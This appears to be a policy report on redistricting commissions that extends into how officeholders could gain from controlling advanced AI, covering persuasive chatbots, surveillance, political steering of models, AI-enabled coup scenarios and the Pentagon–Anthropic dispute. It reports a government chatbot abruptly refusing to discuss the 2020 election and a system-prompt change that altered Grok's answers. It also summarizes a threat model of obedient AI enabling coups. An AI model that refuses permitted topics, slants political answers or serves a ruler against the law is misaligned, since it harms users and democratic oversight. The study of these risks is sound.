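McCartan and colleagues estimate that replacing a single-party legislature with an independent commission removes about half a seat of partisan advantage in a state and raises the share of competitive seats from 25 to 38 percent. Half a seat is a sizable reduction because a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party less than one or two seats per state. The effect also depends on the commission's design. If every state copied Michigan, they project 7.8 more Democratic seats, because the existing maps favored Republicans on balance. Ohio's and New York's systems, in which the parties keep vetoes or a share of control, would have a smaller effect. The researchers warn that these nationwide projections extrapolate from their data.

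The study assumes that, without reform, the reforming states would have changed in the same way as the others. Researchers usually check this assumption against earlier periods, but the precinct data for earlier rounds are not publicly available. The study has only 87 observations, and its game predicts the wrong institution as the final map-drawer in more than a third of them, mostly because it overestimates how often courts intervene. The game also assumes that the parties never cooperate, so the leeway score leaves out deals like California's in 2001.

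Simpler comparisons give similar results. *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do*, published by Good Authority, reports that commissions drew competitive congressional districts about 10 percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, but competitive state legislative districts only about 2.5 points more often. In Arizona, Schneer and his coauthors found that 24 of the 30 state legislative districts became more competitive after the 2011 round. But that is a before-and-after count for one state, and the commission's first round, in 2001, had made little difference. California's predicted share of competitive congressional seats rose from 5 to 18 percent in 2011, according to an analysis that Cain cites, but the 2001 bargain had left so few close districts that almost any new map would have had more.

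Kenny had been more cautious before the 2026 study. In a review of the research, Ansolabehere and Kenny (2024) concluded that commissions seem to do slightly better than legislatures on average, but that the effects are often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They say the effect is hard to isolate because a state that creates a commission usually adopts stricter and clearer criteria at the same time, and courts can review the map whoever draws it. Divided government also produces more balanced maps, because each party has to bargain with the other. They think court intervention has probably done far more for fairness than commissions have.

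The 2026 study is better evidence than most of what that review covers, but it does not overturn this last point, because its score combines the effects of vetoes, court review and the choice of map-drawer. It supports the claim that taking control away from politicians makes maps fairer, but does not show how much of the improvement comes from the commissioners themselves.

### Persily's defence of incumbents

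In 2002 Issacharoff wanted courts to intervene against maps that protect sitting members. Persily (2002), in *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses*, replied that such maps do not entrench legislatures. He pointed out that turnover was high in state legislatures and the House, that party control of state chambers changed often, and that a surprising number of congressional districts were competitive in presidential elections. House members also won re-election at about the same rate as senators. This comparison is his best evidence, because senators represent whole states, whose borders don't change. Whatever keeps senators in office, such as money and name recognition, probably keeps many House members there too.

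The turnover figures are less persuasive. They include members who retire from safe seats and are succeeded by party colleagues, even though voters have removed nobody. Persily was also defending maps that protect incumbents, whereas many of the worst maps since then have protected one party. In 2018 Wisconsin's voters elected Democrats to every statewide office on the ballot, but Republicans kept 63 of 99 State Assembly seats under a map they had drawn in 2011. Part of that gap reflects the concentration of Democrats in Milwaukee and Madison. But in 2024, after a court challenge had forced a new map, Democrats gained ten Assembly seats even though Trump carried the state.

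Later data partly support Persily. McCartan and colleagues' estimate implies that about 62 percent of seats would be uncompetitive even under a commission, so most safe seats would survive the reform. But he was too pessimistic in thinking that nonpartisan redistricting was nearly impossible to institutionalize, since California's commission has now completed two rounds of maps. His claim that protecting incumbents benefits representation and governance is harder to test. Experienced legislators know more than new ones, but voters can reelect them without districts drawn to protect incumbents.

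### Cain's finding about suspicion

California's Republicans distrusted the commission from the start. They suspected that its unaffiliated members were secret Democrats, and they disliked its choice of staff. Cain saw little objective evidence of serious bias in the maps, but the party challenged them in the state supreme court, which rejected its claims. The party also collected signatures for a referendum on the state Senate map. Voters kept that map in 2012, after its opponents had stopped campaigning.

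Cain concludes that the commissions largely removed legislators' conflict of interest but not partisan suspicion. He thinks stricter screening of commissioners would not help, because politicians judge a map by who gains from it, regardless of who drew it. A party that expects to lose seats has good reason to sue even if it believes the commissioners were honest. He also predicted that commissions with equal numbers from each party and supermajority rules could deadlock as the parties moved further apart.

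The prediction held in New York after the 2020 census. The state's bipartisan commission could not agree on a plan, so the legislature adopted its own map, which critics called a Democratic gerrymander. The state's highest court threw it out and had an expert draw another. Virginia's commission, half of whose members were legislators, also deadlocked, and the state's supreme court drew the maps. California's commission, in contrast, has adopted its maps on time both times it has drawn them.

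The evidence about ordinary voters is more encouraging. Schneer reports that people in states with independent commissions are more likely to call their state's process fair than people in states where legislatures draw the maps. Other differences between these states could explain the result, but it suggests that Cain's finding applies mainly to politicians and activists, who follow redistricting closely.

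Cain would reduce the suspicion by having citizen commissioners judge a competition between maps, open to the public, instead of drawing the lines themselves. In New Jersey's version of this competition, delegations from the two parties submit maps and a tiebreaking member chooses between them. Each side has a reason to moderate its map, because the tiebreaker can pick the other one. Under Cain's proposal, the parties would still have to trust the judges, but they would have less to lose, since the competing maps should be more similar.

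### Commissions that run elections

In many countries an electoral commission also registers voters, counts ballots and declares the winner. The cross-national evidence on whether its independence matters is mixed, even though one would expect independence to matter more for these tasks than for redistricting, because a dishonest government can do more damage through them than by moving a boundary.

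The political scientists Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo studied elections in 19 Latin American countries in *Electoral Governance Matters* (2008). They found that elections were better where electoral commissions were professional and independent of the parties, even after controlling for other political and economic conditions. They also found that formal independence helps where politicians are likely to respect the rules. Sarah Birch compared a wider set of countries the same year and found that voters had no more confidence in elections run by legally independent commissions, and if anything had less.

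Both results could be accurate. Countries often create an independent commission because people distrust their elections, so low confidence may be the cause of the commission and not its effect. Denmark has never needed a commission, and its elections, which a government ministry oversees, rank among the cleanest in the world. Venezuela's constitution makes the electoral authority an independent branch of government, but in July 2024 that authority declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected without publishing the results by polling station. Tally sheets that the opposition had collected showed him losing badly.

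Mexico is the most hopeful case. A 1996 reform removed the interior minister from the body that ran federal elections. The ruling party lost its majority in the lower house a year later and the presidency in 2000, after 71 years in power. The new commission made it easier for the opposition to win and for people to believe the count, but Mexico had just been through a severe economic crisis, which would have hurt any government. Pressure from the opposition had also both weakened the ruling party and helped produce the reform. Formal independence is therefore a poor guide to how a commission will behave, and we cannot tell from the studies how much of a clean election is due to the commission.

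### Texas, Proposition 50 and the 2026 election

In 2025 President Trump pushed Texas Republicans to redraw the state's congressional districts before the midterm elections, without waiting for the next census. Democratic legislators temporarily left the state to deny the legislature a quorum, but the new map passed. According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (2026), the map turned five Democratic districts into ones Trump would have carried by at least 10 points.

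California's Democrats wanted five seats in return, so the legislature drew a map to replace the commission's and asked voters to put it into force by amending the constitution. In November 2025, about 64 percent voted for the amendment, Proposition 50. The change is temporary, and the text in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution* directs the commission to resume its work in 2031.

Proposition 50 replaced only the congressional map, so California's legislators still do not draw their own districts. But Cain had warned that the two kinds of map are hard to separate, because many state legislators hope to run for Congress. Mike McGuire, who led the state Senate when it passed the new congressional map, won one of the five redrawn seats a year later.

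Other states followed, for different reasons. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) lists several, including Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee and Utah. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee acted after the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act in April 2026, which suggests how much the fairness of maps had depended on federal law. Ohio's constitution required a new map, which a commission drew. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* says the commission consisted mainly of Republicans picked by the party's lawmakers and aimed to gain the party two seats. In Utah, voters had approved an independent commission in 2018, but the legislature reduced it to an advisory role and ignored its maps. A court later threw out the legislature's map and ordered one with a Democratic-leaning seat in Salt Lake City.

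Republicans had redrawn 15 Democratic seats in the hope of winning them. By the evening after the election, Democrats had kept ten, Republicans had taken two, and three were undecided, according to a seat-by-seat list in The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?*. Democrats won all five of California's redrawn seats. In Texas, Republicans had hoped for 30 of the 38 seats and won 24, one fewer than they had held at the start of the previous Congress.

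Many people concluded that the Texas map had backfired. This can happen with a map like the one in the ten-district example, where the ruling party would lose all its narrow seats at once if the swing were large enough. The Texas map relied on Trump's 2024 gains among Latino voters, who were a majority of eligible voters in four of the five target districts, and many of those voters swung back. Republicans lost a Houston district that Trump had carried by 20 points.

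Whether the new maps helped Republicans depends on how many seats they would have won in 2026 under the old maps, not on how many they hoped for or won in 2024. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich 2026) makes this comparison and finds that the new maps saved Republicans several seats nationally, with gains in Texas and Florida, though perhaps not in North Carolina. These seats did not affect control of the House in 2026, when Democrats won at least 257. But the House elected in 2024 divided 220 to 215, and in a year that close, several seats could decide which party controls the House. Voters can overcome a gerrymander, but doing so comfortably in 2026 took the Democrats' best result since 2008.

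The contest also showed that even a well-run commission removes a conflict of interest only inside its own state, while the parties compete for the House across all fifty. If only Texas redraws its map, Republicans can expect extra seats, and California's fair map does nothing to offset them. Each party does better by redrawing regardless of what the other does, even though most voters would be better off if both stopped. A Californian could therefore think highly of the commission and still vote to suspend it. State legislative maps do not create this problem, because Texas Republicans gain nothing when California draws fair districts for its own Assembly, and Proposition 50 left those districts alone.

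The commission did make retaliation slower and more public. Texas's leaders needed only their legislature's approval, while California's had to win a statewide vote and offer a temporary map. But a statewide vote is a weak protection for the minority party. Republicans held only nine of California's 52 seats, and the majority was voting on whether to take five of them. The principle that no one should judge their own case (*nemo iudex*) is little help here, since nearly every voter had a side.

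Only a rule that binds both parties would remove the incentive to retaliate. The Constitution lets Congress impose such a rule for House elections. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have required independent redistricting commissions in every state, but the Senate did not pass it. California's commission is due to draw congressional districts again in 2031, and unless Congress acts before then, the legislature will still draw them in Texas.

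## What could officeholders gain from controlling advanced AI?

An official's gains from controlling advanced AI are harder to estimate than the seats a party gains by redrawing an electoral map, because much of the technology is new and some of it does not exist yet. The table lists six ways to gain and grades the evidence for each. "Documented" means officials have used the power or received the benefit. "Shown in experiments" means researchers have produced the effect in volunteers, but no official is known to have used it. "Forecast" means the gain depends on AI, or on uses of AI, that nobody has seen yet.

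| Possible gain | What the official controls | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading voters | Government chatbots, or influence over the companies that run popular ones | Shown in experiments |
| Watching opponents | The AI tools of police and intelligence agencies | Documented in China, and in a democracy with older spyware |
| Steering what models say about politics | Government purchasing and investigations | Pressure documented, effect on users shown in experiments |
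| Replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order | Automation of the military and civil service | Forecast |
| Timing or directing benefits | Launches, grants, chips and computing time | Documented for ordinary spending, forecast for AI |
| Money from AI firms | Regulation, contracts and export licenses | Documented |

A documented use does not prove a selfish motive, since officials have respectable reasons for wanting most of these powers.

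### Persuading voters

An official who runs a government chatbot could have it argue for his re-election. Whether this would work depends on how persuasive AI is, and the evidence on that has improved a lot since 2025.

In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which people chatted with an AI model that argued for a real candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by less. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

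Those experiments did not compare the models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. To help the humans win, the researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

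| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false, which is worrying if the official has a poor record to defend.

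In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A 1.9-point shift on a scale of agreement does not translate into 1.9 percent of the vote, because most people who move that far will still vote the same way. But the effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign only needs to last until election day.

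None of this favors incumbents by itself, because challengers can rent the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways an advantage could arise. Governments and other rich actors may get better access to the strongest systems, or the companies that build the systems may decide which positions they will argue for, in which case an official would have to influence the company. An incumbent may also have a captive audience. Few people will spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them, but many may have to use a government chatbot to claim a benefit or renew a passport. This last advantage is an inference, because no published experiment has tested political persuasion through a government service.

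Officials have ordinary uses for a persuasive chatbot too. A health department may want to persuade worried parents to vaccinate their children, and a government is entitled to explain its policies. But explaining a popular policy also promotes the people who adopted it.

### Watching opponents

An official who controls the police can use surveillance to learn an opponent's plans, find embarrassing information, or frighten people away from a protest. This used to take a lot of labor because people had to listen to calls and look at photographs. AI can do much of this work, so an agency can watch many more people with the same staff.

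The best statistical evidence comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether local unrest leads governments to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. According to ScienceBlog, they found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a news database and examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Governments in places that had unrest went on to buy more facial-recognition AI.

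A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. They also found that weather that usually brings out protesters had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to innovate more, so repression and the industry supported each other, a cycle MIT News also describes.

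The study is good evidence that officials buy AI to control the public and that it works, but it is weaker evidence about elections, because Chinese local officials do not face competitive ones. They answer to superiors who dislike disorder, so their own careers are at stake. The contracts also do not show how the police used the software, and stopping a protest can be legitimate if the alternative is a riot.

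Elected governments have spied on opponents with older tools. In 2019 Krzysztof Brejza was running the parliamentary campaign of Poland's main opposition when someone hacked his phone with Pegasus, spyware sold to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, counted 33 intrusions over about six months. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages during the campaign. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the ruling party, later confirmed that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition. The ruling party won the election, though nobody can say how much the hacking contributed. Pegasus extracts the contents of one phone at a time. AI would make it easier to sort through the contents of thousands of phones, but there is no public case of an elected government using advanced AI in this way.

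Police use facial recognition to find missing children and identify murder suspects, and counterintelligence officers may need to watch a politician whom a foreign state is trying to recruit. A rule that kept AI away from the security services would therefore be foolish. But secrecy makes self-serving uses of AI harder to spot than self-serving district maps, which the public can see.

### Steering what models say about politics

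People who talk to a campaign chatbot know it is meant to persuade them, but they may assume a general-purpose model is neutral when they ask it which party caused inflation. An official who could shape such answers could influence voters without campaigning.

Changing a chatbot's answers is not technically difficult. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things such as baseball. The company said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. A few sentences had altered what every user saw. An employee made the change, not a government, and users noticed because the result was absurd. They might not have noticed a small change in how favorably Grok described the economy.

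Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested subtler bias in an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants gave opinions on obscure political topics and divided a city budget after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. People in both parties moved toward the bias of the chatbot they had used. The researchers chose topics that few people knew much about, so the effect was probably larger than a biased model could have on someone's opinion of a president.

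Governments have already pressured developers over political content. In China, rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese models avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. American officials have less power over developers, but the government is a large customer and officials can open investigations.

Trump's July 2025 order against bias in the government's AI models, known as the "woke AI" order, works through purchasing. It requires models to be "truth-seeking" and neutral, and contracts must let the government charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules. The complaint had some basis, since Google's image generator had drawn racially diverse Vikings and popes in 2024, which Google admitted was a mistake. A government that buys software for civil servants of both parties has good reason to want it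 accurate and neutral. The order also tells agencies to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market.

But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and no comparable one on the right. Companies also tend to sell governments a version of the model they sell everyone else, so they may find it easier to adjust the model for all users than to maintain two sets of political answers. It is unclear whether any company has done this because of the order.

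The political interest is more obvious in a smaller case. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's elected Republican attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this possible consumer deception and demanded internal documents. Someone who thinks the question was silly and the rankings worthless can still object to a prosecutor investigating an unflattering opinion about the leader of his party. It is less clear whether political interest explains America.gov's sudden refusal to discuss the 2020 election, because nobody has established the cause.

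### Replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. The troops did not do it, and the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

Yoon, an elected president, failed partly because he needed other people to obey him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, leak, strike or work slowly, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing. If AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed only the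 ruler, he would no longer need their consent. A general strike would have little effect because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually discard even the people who helped him take power.

An officeholder would not have to automate the whole army before attempting a coup. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as the rest of the military did not intervene.

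The argument does not require a leader who plans a coup from the start. In one scenario that Forethought describes, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is doing the same. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether they are legal. A leader might want obedient systems for everyday reasons, because they are quicker and do not leak, and discover later what else they make possible. (The heads of AI companies could try something similar, which the same work treats as an equally serious danger.)

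Much depends on whether the people who build and buy AI systems insist that the systems follow the law. Forethought expects strong pressure for this, especially in the military, but worries that a determined head of state could overcome it. If engineers could make AI systems reliably lawful, and nobody could secretly retrain them, automation might make illegal orders harder to carry out. Such systems would not obey out of fear of losing a job, as an official might. Automation could therefore strengthen or remove the check that officials provide by refusing illegal orders, depending on who writes the systems' instructions.

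There is no known case of an official using AI to get around subordinates who refused an unlawful order, so this gain remains a forecast. In April 2025 Forethought said the danger required AI far beyond what existed then, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyber offense. AI has improved quickly since. The US military has confirmed using advanced AI in the conflict with Iran but says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

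Elected leaders can fairly complain about reluctant subordinates. Voters choose a government to carry out a program, and officials who stall lawful instructions are overruling the voters. Robots can also go into places where soldiers would die. But a system obedient enough to end bureaucratic stalling might also have obeyed an order to remove lawmakers from parliament in Seoul.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

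An AI company that limits what the state may do with its models can check the state's power, as a reluctant official can. In 2026 the US government tried to remove one such limit in a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on the department's use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's executives on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the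 company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), that label was historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

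Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a human, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It said it accepted the military's right to make military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government argues that the law, not a vendor's contract, should limit what the military does. "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief," Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) made the practical case that a military that depends on a model in wartime cannot plan properly if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses of it. This argument is serious because nobody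 elected Anthropic's executives, and where to draw the line on surveillance is a value judgment. It is less persuasive where the law is out of date, since "all lawful uses" then permits whatever Congress has not thought about.

Two federal courts have since reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The court noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but ruled that it could not punish a critic with a blacklist that extended to companies' unrelated business.

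In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case over a second designation, made under a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. It said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whereas the first concerns an "adversary". The majority also found that the designation responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

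On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

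Whoever wins, the case documents severe pressure on a developer that would not allow certain uses. There is no public evidence that officials wanted Claude in order to watch their opponents or stay in office. The pressure may still affect other companies, which have now seen what can happen to a developer that refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised the same concerns.

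### Benefits before an election

Politicians were timing good news for elections long before AI. In April 2020, seven months before Trump stood for re-election, the Treasury printed his name on millions of pandemic relief checks. There is a lot of research on this practice, and its findings are fairly modest. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in 2005 that governments run larger deficits in election years mainly in new democracies, perhaps because voters in older ones have learned to recognize the tactic. Politicians seem to keep directing money to their allies even in established democracies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found in 2010 that American congressional districts get 4 to 5 percent more federal spending when their representative belongs to the president's party.

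No published study has tested whether this applies to AI, so applying it is an inference. An official could give a swing state's university time on a federal supercomputer, speed up a chip export license for a company with a factory there, or open a popular AI service just before an election. America.gov opened five weeks before the 2026 midterms, but that is weak evidence of an electoral motive because almost any launch date falls before some election. Similarly, a supercomputer's location may reflect where enough electricity is available rather than how local people vote.

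The more important temptation may be to delay something unpopular. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward a president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars in later damage. A pause in AI development would resemble preparedness. Falling share prices and postponed medical research would be visible at once, but if the pause worked, nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. An official who thought in September that a pause was needed might persuade herself that it could wait until after the November election.

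This gain is also open to officeholders of any party. If voters find out, they can still punish those responsible at the next election, as they can when a government puts a hospital in a marginal seat to win votes.

### Campaign money and family businesses

Officials who regulate AI can receive money from the people they regulate, and this is the best-documented gain in the table. Most of the campaign money goes through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

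The largest super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it wants a single, light federal approach to AI regulation. Its strategy was to run ads about subjects such as immigration and the economy, often without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) lists several Trump-endorsed candidates among those the group supported, though it also backed Democrats. Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. By September, Public First's network had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars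 into 2026 election* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates won. Those win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money from crypto and AI groups in competitive races backed losing candidates. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Musk personally spent more than $445 million on the election, and that about half of it went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races.

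Leading the Future's best-known success came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First had spent $15 million to help him. The effort also led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Days before the general election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

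The money also doesn't reliably buy a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He may be right about votes that the public notices. But a donor who wants to stop a bill needs only enough allies to delay it in committee or block it in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and few voters follow either process.

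Much of this giving has an innocent explanation. Candidates need money to reach voters, and donors tend to support people who already agree with them. A senator who favors light regulation may have held that view before taking the industry's money. Both sides of the debate donate, so it would also be odd to assume that only one side's candidates had been bought.

Money that goes to an official's own business is harder to defend than money he needs to reach voters. In May 2025 MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, announced that it would make a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto company. Issuers of such currencies earn interest on the money deposited with them. Later that month the administration agreed to a plan to let the United Arab Emirates import large numbers of advanced AI chips, many of them potentially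 for a company with the same chairman as MGX. The *New York Times* investigated both deals and found no evidence that either side had explicitly traded one for the other. The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there was no conflict of interest. The chip plan also had a foreign policy rationale, since it would tie a rich ally to American technology instead of Chinese technology. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again, so voters who think the arrangement corrupt can vote against his party but not against him.

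## Does the case for redistricting commissions carry over to AGI?

Legislators who draw their own districts make themselves harder to vote out. The argument for commissions should therefore carry over to AGI decisions that would let officials do the same, for example by spying on an opponent's campaign. It should fail for decisions that would only let them serve themselves in other ways, such as profiting from a family business deal.

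A short search found no published work that makes this argument about AGI, so the comparison below, including its tests, ratings and numbers, is this report's own. Several authors come close to it. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, sees a good argument in principle for an independent AI commission, "to reduce political pressures in this domain". Those pressures could come from voters, donors or companies as well as from a president who wants to help his party. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) argues for an "insulated regulator" mainly to prevent regulatory capture, citing Boeing, which lobbied for a more relaxed aviation regulator before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A proposal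 in Lawfare would use the independent-agency model to protect safety teams inside AI companies from their own chief executives.

### Five tests

District maps have five features that make a commission a good fit. Each suggests a question to ask about an AGI decision:

1. Directness. Does the official gain from the decision itself, or only if voters approve of it?
2. Entrenchment. Does the decision make the official harder to remove later?
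3. Separability. Could someone else take the decision without also taking over much of general policy?
4. Criteria. Do people broadly agree on how to judge the result?
5. Timing. Does the decision come up on a schedule, or in emergencies?

Directness and entrenchment bear on whether officials should lose the decision. The two often go together, but a chip license that enriches an official's family helps him directly without making him harder to remove. Separability, criteria and timing bear on whether another body could do the job.

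California's voters took district maps away from the legislature without touching its power over schools, taxes or prisons. Few AGI decisions can be separated from other policy so easily. Companies normally decide when to release their models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest ones. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. An independent body that took over those decisions would also have taken over part of trade and defense policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report that the force owes the president must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties,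 standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. An independent body in charge of all those subjects would have powers almost as broad as a government's.

Even for district maps, the criteria are only partly settled, because people disagree about what makes a map fair. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) cites the legal historian Michael Klarman's suggestion that an impartial commission, or even a computer program, could sidestep the dispute. People who cannot agree on a fair map may still accept a fair way of drawing one. It also helps that some criteria, such as the number of people in a district, are easy to check.

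A body that judged whether a model was safe to release would have much less to base its decisions on. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the standard tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate goes out of date when the company changes the model. They recommend certifying a company's testing and monitoring instead of one version of its model. That seems sensible, but the body would learn only whether the company had been careful, and somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

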